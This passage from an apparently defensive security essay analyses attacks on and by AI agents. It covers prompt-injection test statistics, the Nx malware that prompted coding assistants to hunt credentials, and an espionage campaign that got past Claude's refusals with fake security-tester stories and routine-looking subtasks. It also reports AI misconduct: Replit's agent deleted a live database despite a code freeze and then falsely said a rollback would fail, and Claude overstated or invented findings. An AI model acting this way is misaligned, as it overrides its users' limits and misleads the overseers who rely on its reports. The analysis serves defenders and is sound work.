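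The results for the stronger coding tool show why it matters which success rate a developer publishes. The filters cut the share of successful attempts by more than three quarters, but an attacker with 200 attempts at each scenario still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios, only two fewer than before. The filters would help a company much more against an attacker with one or two chances than against one with hundreds.

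Anthropic regards this test as highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the tool on the same 40 scenarios it used for the evaluation. A real attacker wouldn't know the target so well. However, Gray Swan didn't train the tool against Fable 5.1; it trained the earlier version against older Claude models and then ran it unchanged.

All the successful attacks by the stronger tool came when Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.1. That makes little difference to the customer, but it also makes it hard to tell how much these results reveal about Fable 5.1. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking. This doesn't prove that it would have resisted the others, which may have been more dangerous because the classifier had flagged them as looking like cyberattacks.

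Even these figures were soon out of date, because Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November. The attacks are changing too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's competition between late 2025 and August 2026, and describes a new three-week competition against complete agents of the kind customers use. The new competition should give a better idea of the risk to customers than attacks on models without their filters.

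### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers can use successful attacks to train a model to resist similar ones. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment in which the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence.

Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on 560 practice tasks. One tool, PISmith, hijacked the model in 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks. The other, RL-Hammer, hijacked it in 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's working attacks and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on.

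The most effective of those attacks succeeded against the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks (47.5%), and against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11 (27.5%). The researchers think this happened at least partly because the tools kept reusing a trick once they found one that worked. Both tools had checks meant to encourage variety, but these measured differences in wording, so a tool could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training on thousands of attacks might therefore teach the model to resist only a few tricks.

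The experiment was small, and the researchers deliberately chose 40 tasks on which simple attacks had already worked. The difference of eight tasks could be partly luck, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried. The two collections also came from different tools, so they may have differed in more than size. Because the comparison is between two trained models, it doesn't show that training on the larger collection was worse than no training.

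The researchers' system, PIPETTE, rewards an attack tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, but attackers who could rewrite their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. According to Zorz, the trained version of Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original, so its added safety didn't come just from refusing tasks.

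For a buyer, the number of attacks in a vendor's test is a poor measure of the test's quality, because ten thousand rewordings of one trick cover far less than ten thousand different tricks would.

### What defenders can no longer rely on

An administrator can reasonably check just once whether a firewall blocks a particular connection, but a company learns very little from testing an agent against an attack once. If the attack works 1% of the time, the agent still has a 37% chance of passing a hundred tests in a row. The company would need about 300 consecutive passes to be 95% confident that the attack works less than 1% of the time. That result would apply only to that attack, in that scenario, on that version of the model.

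The browser test in which no attack succeeded needs similar care. If its 1,100 attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.3%. But attempts in the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, so the test may be equivalent to little more than 110 independent attempts, and the rate could then be as high as 2.7%. These calculations also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

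Replaying an incident is also less informative when an attack works only some of the time. Suppose Maria's colleague gives ticket 2087 to the agents again and they ignore Tom's instruction. If the instruction works one time in five, there is a 33% chance that five replays in a row will fail, so the colleague shouldn't conclude that Tom's text was harmless. A successful replay would show that the text can hijack the agents, but not that it did so in the original incident.

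A better method is to run the task many times both with and without the instruction. If the agents copied the details in 40 of 200 runs with Tom's text and in none of 200 without it, the text would be a very likely cause. This works only if the company kept the full input and can still use the same version of the model with the same settings. In the competition's follow-up tests, the same set of attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Participants had written some of those attacks for the older model, which exaggerates the difference. Even so, an investigator who replayed an old incident on the new model could easily get a misleading result.

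Detection rules that look for a specific sequence of actions have a related weakness. A rule might flag an agent that opens a confidential ticket and then updates another one, but the same injected text could lead the agent to email the details or put them in a summary instead. It is safer to base a rule on the result, such as confidential information reaching someone who has no right to see it.

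### What variability costs attackers

Attackers can't rely on a single attempt either. An intruder with a stolen password and a working command can usually predict the result, but someone who emails a prompt injection may not know whether the agent read it, ignored it or warned the user. The assistants that the Nx malware tried to use could also refuse its requests.

Failed attempts can leave evidence. Anthropic points out that every further attempt makes detection more likely, which is why David C suggests investigating failed tool calls. Even a successful attack may be noticed. When participants in the competition got Claude Opus 4.5 to take the harmful action, its reply met the scenario's criteria, including concealment, only about 24% of the time, compared with about 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

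Long attacks are harder still. If a theft requires the agent to make three separate choices in the attacker's favour, and each has a 50% chance, the whole plan works only one time in eight. This may be one reason for an attacker who already has some control to prefer a conventional script, which carries out the remaining steps the same way every time.

Attackers can avoid some of the drawbacks of repeated attempts by spreading them over many victims. Anthropic notes that the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of working, the chance of hijacking at least one agent would be 63%. Each company would see only one suspicious email, so a rule that flags repeated failures wouldn't help. The model provider might have a better chance of noticing, because it would receive the same text from many customers at once.

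## The Nx malware and the assistants that could refuse

On 26 August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of the Nx programming package. The malware stole access tokens with conventional code, but it also sent a prompt to any AI assistant it found on the victim's machine, instructing it to help look for sensitive files. This attack, which researchers call s1ngularity, is the closest known match to an intruder abusing a built-in system tool, though not an exact one, because some of the assistants refused.

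### How the malware reached the assistants

Programmers install Nx about six million times a week. *S1ngularity* (Strumpflohner, 2025), the project's own account, traces the attack to an automated check on the titles of proposed code changes. The check could run part of a title as commands, which let a stranger run code on Nx's systems. This older kind of injection didn't involve a language model, and developers know how to prevent it. The attacker used it to steal the token Nx used to publish new versions.

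The malicious versions were available for four hours. The team recognised them because they lacked the signed record of origin that Nx's real releases carry. The public registry still let people install them. Some victims got the malware without choosing to install anything. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an employee whose code editor had an Nx extension, which fetched the malware as an update.

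Once running, the malware collected the victim's tokens and posted them in a new public project on the victim's GitHub account. It also checked for three command-line coding assistants: Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it tried to start the assistant in a mode that doesn't ask the user to approve each action, and requested a list of files that might be worth stealing. Conventional code then uploaded the files.

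Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reports that in June 2025 a Russian state-backed group was already deploying malware that used a language model to write its commands. That malware contacted a model over the internet, probably with stolen credentials, whereas the Nx malware used assistants that its victims had installed and logged in to. StepSecurity called the Nx attack the first known case of malware exploiting developers' AI tools in this way.

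### How often the assistants helped

Two security companies analysed data that the malware had published. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found at least one assistant on roughly half of the victims' machines, and most of those machines had Claude. About 15% of all victims had Gemini and 5% had Amazon Q. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Inside the Credential Leak* (2025) puts the share with an assistant at 33%. The companies used different samples and may have counted differently, so the true share is uncertain.

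Having an assistant on the machine often didn't help the attacker. GitGuardian found the requested list on only 95 (26%) of the 366 machines where the malware had tried to use an assistant. It concluded that many assistants had refused, some explaining that the request looked like an attempt to collect credentials. GitGuardian suggested that these refusals might be an "unintentional but valuable security control".

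Wiz's breakdown suggests that many of the failures had causes other than refusal. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and Amazon Q, which uses Claude models, behaved similarly. Gemini refused less often, but almost a quarter of the requests to it failed because, by default, it could look only in its working folder. Other assistants had run out of credit, lacked valid login details, or needed the user's approval before they would work unsupervised. Many that did search looked only in Nx's own folder and returned the same 14 or 15 harmless files.

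If a quarter of the assistants on GitGuardian's 366 machines refused, refusals would account for about 90 of the 271 missing lists. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from two samples, but it suggests that ordinary faults and restrictions stopped more searches than refusals did.

Wiz also reports that the AI step stole data in under a quarter of cases. This rate probably measures something different from GitGuardian's 26%. Wiz found stolen files in 250 cases out of a sample of more than a thousand, so its rate seems to include victims who had no assistant. If GitGuardian's rate also included such victims, it would be about 9%.

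The attacker revised the request during the attack, producing at least three versions. One added a cover story to reassure the assistants, but this seems to have backfired, since Wiz reports that it led to refusals.

### What the AI step added to the theft

The assistants contributed little. Wiz found fewer than 100 distinct working credentials, mostly for AI services and cloud platforms, in the 20,000 files stolen with their help. It saw no sign that the assistants had helped steal any cryptocurrency data. GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets in the whole leak, and about half still worked when it checked.

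Most of the later damage came from the stolen GitHub tokens. Two days after the first thefts, attackers began using the tokens to make victims' private projects public. Wiz counted more than 6,700 such projects and GitGuardian counted 10,767, and both found thousands of working credentials in them.

One victim lost control of its cloud systems within 72 hours. Google Cloud reports that an attacker started with a developer's stolen GitHub token and reached an automated deployment account that had far more permissions than it needed. The attacker used that account to create an administrator role, then copied stored files and shut down production systems.

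According to the report's detailed account, the malware stole the decisive token directly, and the AI search was only an attempt to find more. The attacker would have had the token even if the assistant had refused. The report's opening summary can be read as crediting language models with much of the attack, since it describes attackers using them to automate credential theft and move into the cloud, but the detailed account doesn't support that reading.

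### A tool that can judge a request

An ordinary search program would have run the same search on every machine, because it can't consider why someone wants a list of files. An assistant receives the request in everyday language, which may reveal the purpose, and its training gives it some basis for refusing.

The company that makes the assistant can also change how it responds for all users at once. Google did this after it discovered experimental malware that prompted Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that the company disabled the resources behind the malware, then adjusted Gemini and its classifiers to refuse such requests. Antivirus companies similarly update every customer when they send out a new signature, but Google could change the tool the attacker was trying to use.

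This is an advantage over PowerShell. Microsoft can update PowerShell, but can't easily make it block thieves without also blocking administrators, since both may type the same command. When a model runs on its maker's servers, customers don't have to install the update. But the maker has to notice the abuse first, and the malicious Nx versions were available for only four hours. None of the published accounts describes a maker changing its assistant in that time.

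Central control also means that if a new version of the model is less cautious, every customer becomes more exposed at once, and most of them probably won't know.

Refusals are also unreliable, partly for the same reasons that hijacking attempts succeed only some of the time. The request was hard to judge because programmers often have good reasons to ask where their configuration files are, and an assistant that always refused would be irritating to use. Attackers can also disguise their purpose, and Google's researchers saw some attackers get past Gemini's refusals with a false story.

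An attacker with many victims doesn't need every assistant to comply. By GitGuardian's figures, 95 of 366 machines produced the list. Wiz also found two or more assistants on roughly 15% of victims' machines. If malware prompts each of them, one assistant's refusal offers little protection once another has complied.

Attackers kept trying after Nx. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that Google believes the rapid adoption of AI coding tools contributed to several large compromises of shared software in 2025 and early 2026. Pillar Security's *Hackerbot Claw Adversarial Agent Targets Top GitHub Repos* describes a campaign in which the attacker was an AI agent. The agent published a malicious editor extension that called on five assistants to help steal credentials.

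The same campaign provides better evidence for the value of refusal than Nx does. One of the targeted projects used Claude Code to review proposed changes, and the attacking agent replaced the file containing the project's instructions to Claude Code. Claude Code detected and refused the new instructions within 82 seconds. According to Pillar Security, no other control in the campaign stopped an attack while it was happening. This was one success in one attempt, so we can't infer from it how often refusal would work. But the refusal prevented the attack on that project's assistant, whereas the Nx malware stole tokens whatever the assistant did.

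### Models that run on the victim's own device

The makers of Claude and Gemini can watch for misuse because those models run on company servers. Two papers examine a more literal form of living off the land, in which the model is already on the victim's device.

In October 2025, Oesch and Hutchins, with two colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, tested an attack in which the attacker had already taken over an employee's account. Their program looked for a language model on the computer and prompted it to write the harmful parts of the attack, so a scanner examining the original file wouldn't have found them. The finished program deleted files from another AI model's training data and set itself to run whenever the computer started. The researchers call it a basic proof of concept and give no success rate.

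An intruder who relies on the victim's model has to use whichever one is there. The model in the demonstration, a small version of Google's Gemma, refused an openly malicious request but complied after the researchers gave it a false justification. It wrote routine pieces of the program without objecting. The paper therefore recommends that companies treat a model's safety training as a security feature. Some people install "uncensored" models, whose restrictions have been removed, for legitimate purposes such as fiction writing. The paper compares the risk of installing them to that of installing extra administrative tools.

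Its other proposals resemble the official advice on living off the land. Companies should log what users ask a model and what it answers, set alerts for unusual requests, and give the model only the tools it needs. People who don't need it to write code should be able to turn that ability off. The paper also suggests blocking any generated code that uses common system tools such as PowerShell, which seems too strict for administrators, who may want a model to write such code. The intruder in this scenario controls the user's account, so the logs would have to be stored where that account couldn't alter them.

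*Living off the Local Model*, a November 2026 paper, examined Gemini Nano, the small model that Chrome can download to a computer. The paper assumed that an intruder already had an ordinary user's access, for example through phishing. In a simulated theft, the model read a password from an artificial webcam picture of a desk, used it to open an encrypted archive, and identified which of five files held a private key.

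The model succeeded in 41 of 50 trials (82%) when the researchers gave it a step-by-step plan, and in 60% when they gave it only a general goal. It seems to plan poorly but follow someone else's plan fairly well. In a separate test on program files, it flagged 93% of those that contained credentials. About a third of the files it flagged contained none, but that test deliberately included misleading examples. When the researchers replaced those examples with ordinary files, the share of flagged files without credentials fell to a tenth.

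In seven of the nine failures with a plan, the model misread the password at first and ran out of steps, and in the other two it chose the wrong file. None was a refusal, perhaps because there was little in the task to object to. Someone who had forgotten the password to their own archive could ask for much the same help.

The maker's advantage is also much weaker with Gemini Nano. Google can improve the model in later versions, but it can't watch for misuse because the model runs entirely on the device. Better versions may also help intruders, since finding and summarising information is useful to them.

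The researchers reported to Google that a script could bypass a check meant to ensure that a person had started the model's download. Google decided not to fix it. Chrome's security policy excludes attacks by software already running with the user's permissions, on the grounds that such software can do anything the user can. That is a reasonable policy for a browser maker, but it leaves the problem to the companies whose employees use Chrome.

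The paper advises those companies to decide deliberately whether they want the model. Administrators can disable it, but they lose the features that depend on it. If they keep it, they can watch for suspicious behaviour on the computer itself, such as a script starting the browser, though the researchers haven't tested these warning signs on real company logs. The researchers also want browser makers to report when the model is in use and to show the user an indicator like the one that shows a camera is on.

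Intruders may eventually not need the victim's model. *From Billion-Scale to Million-Scale Language Models* (2026) considers malware that carries a small model. The attacker could then choose a model that doesn't refuse, but would no longer be living off the land because they would be bringing in their own tool.

### Refusal as evidence and as a barrier

Defenders can't assume that an AI assistant is a neutral tool. On some of the Nx victims' machines, an assistant refused a request from an authorized account because of the request's apparent purpose. The ability to refuse doesn't make an assistant responsible for the theft in cases where it complied. The attacker wrote the request, though the assistant's maker had some influence over the answer.

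A refusal is also useful evidence. A log of ordinary commands can show that someone searched for credentials, but a defender has to work out why. If an assistant has recorded that a request looked like theft, the defender has a reason to investigate that machine, even if antivirus software found nothing. Google Cloud advises companies to examine the use of language models as closely as they examine the use of administrative command-line tools, and to check agents' logs for unusual searches.

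However, searching only for refusals can miss the machines where the assistant helped the attacker, because their logs may contain no objection. Some refusals will also be false alarms, caused by legitimate requests that sounded suspicious, and a refusal can alert defenders only if someone reads the logs. Nx's team recognised the malicious versions by their missing signatures, with help from members of the public who raised the alarm, and no published account describes a refusal exposing the attack.

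A model's refusal is worth having only in addition to other barriers. Sophos' *When AI Doesn't Know the Target Is Real* takes this view, recommending fixed technical controls wherever possible and valuing a model's safeguards as an extra layer. The response to Nx supports this view. Almost 80% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked on the evening of 29 August, three days after the attack began. GitHub then cancelled them in bulk, and Wiz found that only about 5% remained valid. Nx stopped using the kind of publishing token that the attacker had stolen, and a person now has to approve each release.

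## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

The Nx malware used its victims' AI assistants. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025, the attackers ran their own agent, built around Claude Code, so the attack didn't depend on victims having AI assistants. The campaign is a useful test of the assumption that people have time to respond between an intruder's steps.

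### How the group divided the work

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying affected organisations.

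A person began each operation by entering a target. The group's software split the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several instances of Claude, which examined the target's systems, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them. A person reviewed the findings and decided whether to go ahead with the break-in. Once inside, Claude collected login credentials, tested where each one worked and mapped the network. People decided whether to use those credentials to go further and, at the end, chose which data to take. Claude also kept records, so the group could resume work after a break or pass its access to another team.

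Anthropic gives times for two examples:

| Stage | Claude's work | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and breaking in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Searching a database and sorting its contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the timing, volume and pattern of the activity, but doesn't explain the calculation. Measured by time alone, people did 1% to 14% of the work in these two examples, so the estimate presumably includes other tasks, such as setting up each operation. People also made the most important decisions, so their small share of the work understates their control.

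At its peak the campaign made thousands of requests, at a sustained rate of several operations per second. Anthropic takes this as proof that the model was working autonomously. The rate rules out a person typing every command, but an ordinary vulnerability scanner can work that fast. What Claude did with the results is better evidence that a model was making choices. For example, it worked out which credentials opened which systems and which stolen data had intelligence value.

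The campaign only partly resembles living off the land. The group relied mostly on free security-testing programs, which it ran on its own machines. Inside a victim's network, Claude used stolen credentials to query services that were already there, much as Volt Typhoon's operators had done by hand. In the database example, it also created a new user account so it could get back in later, which a company that reviews new accounts might notice. The older advice about stolen credentials and unnecessary access therefore still applies when a model chooses the commands.

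### What a deceived employee could have checked

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests like these. The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security companies and were doing defensive testing, and they split the work into tasks that each looked routine.

The story was plausible because companies do pay security testers to break into their networks. An experienced tester hired by a criminal group's fake security company might also believe it, just as a Binance engineer fell for a fake job interview. But the tester could ask to see the client's written permission, look up the client's phone number independently and call to confirm. The tester could also ask colleagues about the company, and after a few weeks might wonder why a security test involved sorting the client's private data by its value for espionage.

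Claude had little to go on except what the operators gave it. A model with internet access can look up a security company, but it can't confirm that the person typing works there. If Claude had asked for written permission, the operators could have forged a document. Because different instances did different jobs, any one instance may not have had enough information to recognise the attack. After a refusal, an operator can often start a new conversation and try another story on a model that, unlike an employee, doesn't remember refusing.

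The model's maker can do some of the checking instead. Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) explains that the security company needed an exception from Anthropic to test one of Anthropic's models as an attacker. Such an exception depends on who the customer is, which the maker can investigate outside the conversation.

The maker can also examine many conversations together. If a fake company deceived 50 testers separately, probably nobody would see all of their work, but Anthropic could see what every instance of Claude was doing. Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, although by then the group had already broken into some of its targets.

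This protection disappears if attackers run a model on their own computers. Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) found that criminals often discussed doing so but mostly went back to commercial models. The models they ran themselves made more mistakes and needed expensive hardware. I expect these obstacles to shrink as freely available models improve.

### Invented findings and missing evidence

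Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its results and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a critical discovery. The group therefore had to check everything Claude claimed to have found, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Such mistakes might also help defenders, since trying a password that doesn't work leaves a failed login in the victim's records.

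Anthropic believes this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale." People still approved the break-in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data, but Claude did most of the work between those approvals.

The main outside complaint is the lack of published evidence. Check Point Research points out that independent verification was limited because Anthropic published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, that other investigators can search for. Anthropic also didn't name the victims, and it could see only the group's use of Claude. Outsiders therefore have to take Anthropic's word for the number of targets, the model's share of the work and the link to China.

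The report is embarrassing for Anthropic, since its product was used to spy on governments, but it is also an advertisement for what the product can do. Anthropic uses the case to argue that companies need models like Claude for defence. I don't think these interests cast much doubt on the basic events, but they are a reason to be careful with the more impressive claims, such as the 80 to 90% figure.

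### Campaigns in 2026

A breach of nine Mexican government agencies provides more independent evidence, because investigators recovered records from the attacker's own servers. Check Point Research reports that one person carried out the breach between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, exposing roughly 400 million records. The attacker used Claude Code to break in and explore, and GPT-4.1 to analyse the stolen data. Claude refused at first, but the attacker got around the refusal.

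The records contain 1,088 typed instructions, which led to 5,317 commands in 34 sessions. That is about five commands per instruction, so this attacker seems to have directed the work much more closely than GTG-1002 did. The two cases are hard to compare, though, because an instruction might be a single word or a detailed plan.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, GTG-1002's methods had spread to every type of attacker the company investigated. People still chose the targets and reviewed what their agents had stolen. One Russian espionage group used agents to monitor whether security products could detect its malware. When a product could, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. This weakens defences based on signatures, because an attacker may be able to rebuild malware faster than antivirus companies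 can learn to recognise it.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, used Claude to speed up their attacks. One went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another used agents for nearly all of the work and collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens for over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

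The affiliates also stole keys that let them use AI services on their victims' accounts. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. This complicates the distinction between an attacker's agent and a victim's, because the attacker directed the agent but reached the model through a victim's account. A company might first notice this kind of theft in its AI bill.

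Anthropic describes these cases as its most notable, not as typical misuse. Its report includes indicators of compromise for the Russian group, so other investigators can check more of the company's account than they could in 2025.

Attackers no longer have to build this kind of system themselves. Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) examined a security-testing platform whose users set an objective and leave AI agents to pursue it. The company found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. It also gained access to attackers' control screens, strong evidence that criminals use the platform. But ARTEX was made for security testing, so the number of systems doesn't show how many criminals use it, let alone how many attacks succeeded.

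Reports about ordinary breaches are less alarming. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI" and blames the vast majority of successful intrusions on basic human and systemic failures. In October 2026, Checkmarx's *Fears of Advanced AI Attacks Haven’t Materialized, but There’s Still a Threat* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using data from Mandiant, Verizon and Microsoft. It found that breaches still had familiar causes: unpatched flaws, stolen credentials and accounts with too much access.

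These findings are compatible with the cases above, because the statistics count an agent's login with a stolen password as a stolen-password case. In most of the cases Check Point Research studied, the model's role came to light through an attacker's mistake or the AI provider's monitoring rather than the victims' defences. Breach statistics could therefore undercount attacks that used agents. But they still show which weaknesses need fixing, because an agent with a stolen password can't log in if the password doesn't work.

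### How much time defenders have

Security companies often measure an intruder's pace by "breakout time", the time between breaking in and moving to another machine. CrowdStrike found that breakout time in criminal intrusions in 2025 averaged 29 minutes, and the fastest was 27 seconds.

Companies' own response times are usually longer. Kohgadai (2026), in *AI SOC Statistics*, reports that staff take an average of 56 minutes to look at an alert, based on a survey of nearly 300 security leaders. Another survey, described in Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts*, found that the average investigation takes 75 minutes. If an alert goes off as soon as the intruder gets in, the averages give this timeline:

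| Time after the break-in | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 seconds | The fastest intruder of 2025 reaches a second machine |
| 29 minutes | An average criminal intruder reaches a second machine |
| 56 minutes | Someone first looks at the alert |
| 2 hours 11 minutes | That person finishes investigating |

Even if someone began investigating an alert immediately, the average intruder would reach a second machine 46 minutes before the investigation ended. Companies that use AI reported cutting investigation times by about a third, according to Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (2026). That would shorten a 75-minute investigation to about 50 minutes, which is still too long. To stop the average intruder from spreading, a company would have to let software disconnect a suspicious machine before anyone had finished investigating, and accept that it would sometimes disconnect an innocent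 employee.

The timeline is only a rough guide. CrowdStrike measured real intrusions, while the surveys asked about alerts in general, many of which turn out to be harmless. Staff probably look at the most serious alerts sooner. Prophet Security, which sells AI for investigating alerts, was behind both surveys, so it benefits if companies think their staff are too slow.

The figures also don't show that AI agents caused the problem. CrowdStrike's average includes intrusions by people using ordinary scripts, and its press release gives no separate average for agents. Kutscher reports that, in Mandiant's data, the median time between one criminal group breaking in and handing access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The time fell because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The figure doesn't measure how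 fast intruders spread through a network.

Whole campaigns are much slower than their individual steps. In Mandiant's data for 2025, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024, so companies were taking longer to find intruders even though criminals were moving faster. The median for espionage was 122 days, and some intruders using one kind of malware stayed for nearly 400.

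Campaigns that use agents can also be long. The Mexican breach lasted about seven weeks, and Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) found several criminal operations that used Claude Code for weeks. Defenders had plenty of time to respond to these campaigns as a whole, provided something alerted them. Kutscher recommends keeping logs for well over the usual 90 days, which would help as much against a long campaign run by an agent as against one run by a person.

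GTG-1002's database searches fall between these extremes. If an alert had gone off when a search began, an investigation of average length would have ended 2 hours 11 minutes later. By then, the shortest searches, which took two hours, would have finished, but the longest would have had nearly four hours left. The assumption about pace fails for many single steps, such as moving to a second machine, but it can still hold for longer stages and often holds for whole campaigns.

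### Decoys for attacking agents

An attacker's agent also has to rely on information it can't verify, which defenders can exploit. Security teams have long planted decoys, such as fake passwords and files, that set off an alert when someone opens or uses them. Employees have no reason to do so, so these alerts tend to be more reliable than most. Some companies now design decoys to mislead agents as well as detect them.

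Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) calls these decoys "context bombs". In October 2026 the company reported 773 test attacks by seven models on a simulated company's cloud account. Each agent started with limited access and had two hours to reach any of nine objectives, such as reading protected data or gaining more privileges. The baseline account already had decoys that set off alerts. Tracebit added nine types of context bomb, first separately and then all together. One type was a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. Others drew the agent into slow or pointless work.

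Townsend (2026) reported in *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* that context bombs cut attack success by up to 91%. That figure is the fall in the average number of objectives reached per attack, from 2.48 to 0.23, when Tracebit used all nine types together. The share of attacks that reached at least one objective fell by about 81%, from 99% to 19%. The second measure is probably more relevant to a company with one secret to protect.

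The results also varied widely between models. With all nine types in place, four models reached no objectives in 40 attacks. OpenAI's Astra still reached at least one objective in eight of its ten attacks, although it took an average of 81 minutes per attack instead of nine. Astra accounted for most of the 13 successful attacks. Tracebit acknowledges that more capable models are harder to deceive.

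The cost of using the models rose from $1.33 to $31.10 per objective reached, about 23-fold. Spending per attack rose only 1.6 to 3.9 times, so most of the increase came from the agents reaching fewer objectives. Even $31 is very little to pay for a company's data, so the extra cost would deter few criminals.

The delay could be more valuable. After five minutes, 41 of 71 ordinary attacks had reached an objective, compared with none of the 70 in which Tracebit used every type of context bomb. But a delay may not be long enough. One type of decoy raised the GLM model's average time to its first objective from four minutes to 31, but the model still reached it in all ten attacks. At a company that took 56 minutes to look at an alert, GLM would have reached that objective before anyone looked.

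The tests have other limits. They used one artificial environment and only about ten attacks per model in each version of it, so a score of zero out of ten doesn't mean the model can't succeed. The two-hour limit may also have ended some attacks that would have worked. Tracebit sells decoys, and it expects its research to end up in future models' training data.

In July, Tracebit had tried a different design in 152 test attacks by five models. It put text in a decoy to trigger the agent's safety training, so that the agent would refuse to continue. This relies on the attacker using a model that refuses harmful requests. Tracebit hadn't tested uncensored models, and different models needed different text. The October decoys mostly exploit the agent's judgement about what is worth attacking, so they don't need it to refuse.

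Decoys were meant for human intruders, so models may not fall for the same ones. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarizes research by Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai, which compared 10,962 decisions by 21 models with those of 47 human security testers. It concludes that deception still works on AI but for different reasons, so companies should change how they use deception. Because the study measured separate decisions, it is less useful for predicting how long a decoy would delay a complete attack.

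*Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, proposed defences of this kind before Tracebit's tests. It described ways to hide valuable systems from an agent, expose the agent with decoys designed for language models, and trap it in loops.

A more aggressive approach is to take control of the attacking agent. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, showed that a web server could hijack a security-testing agent that examined it, using the same basic weakness that let an email redirect Copilot in EchoLeak. All 14 variants of the attack worked on the unprotected agent, and some gave the server's owner a way into the computer running it. They tested only one agent, made by Mayoral-Vilches's own company. Four added layers of protection blocked every variant, and an attacker could add similar protection. A defender who used this method to enter someone else's computer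 might also be breaking the law, and the computer could belong to an honest tester or another victim.

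## Agents that break rules with no intruder present

Most of the incidents so far had an attacker behind them, even if the attacker only wrote an email, but agents also do damage without one. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, published by the data security company Cyera, counts 188 such cases. One of the best known happened in July 2025 on Replit, a service whose coding agent builds software from a user's description.

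### The database deletion at Replit

Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out the agent and had put a freeze on changes to the project. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data.

According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the app was only a demonstration, although the data was real and Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work. The Stack thought the affair was mostly a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for believing what the agent told him about the rollback.

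None of these accounts mentions an attacker. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had run commands without permission, ignored an instruction to wait for approval, and panicked when its queries returned nothing. The agent had just been wrong about the rollback, and this explanation may not reflect why it acted as it did.

Replit's setup helps explain the deletion. The service used one database for previewing, testing and running an app, so an agent doing development work could reach real data, and the freeze evidently didn't block the agent's commands. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones. A spokesperson quoted in the AI Incident Database said developers had previously had to set up this separation themselves.

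In April 2026, a coding agent erased three months of customer data at the company PocketOS in nine seconds, and people again argued about who was to blame. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the founder, Jer Crane, blamed the coding tool Cursor and the model, Claude Opus, while people online blamed Crane.

### From deceived to complicit

An agent can go wrong in several ways even if nobody attacked it. It may be completely deceived, with nothing in its input to suggest that its actions are harmful. Claude came fairly close to this in the 2025 espionage campaign, when the operators posed as security testers. An agent may instead notice that something is wrong and continue, or it may choose a harmful act that nobody requested or suggested. Cases can also fall between these, because agents vary in how much evidence of harm they have and how much initiative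 they take.

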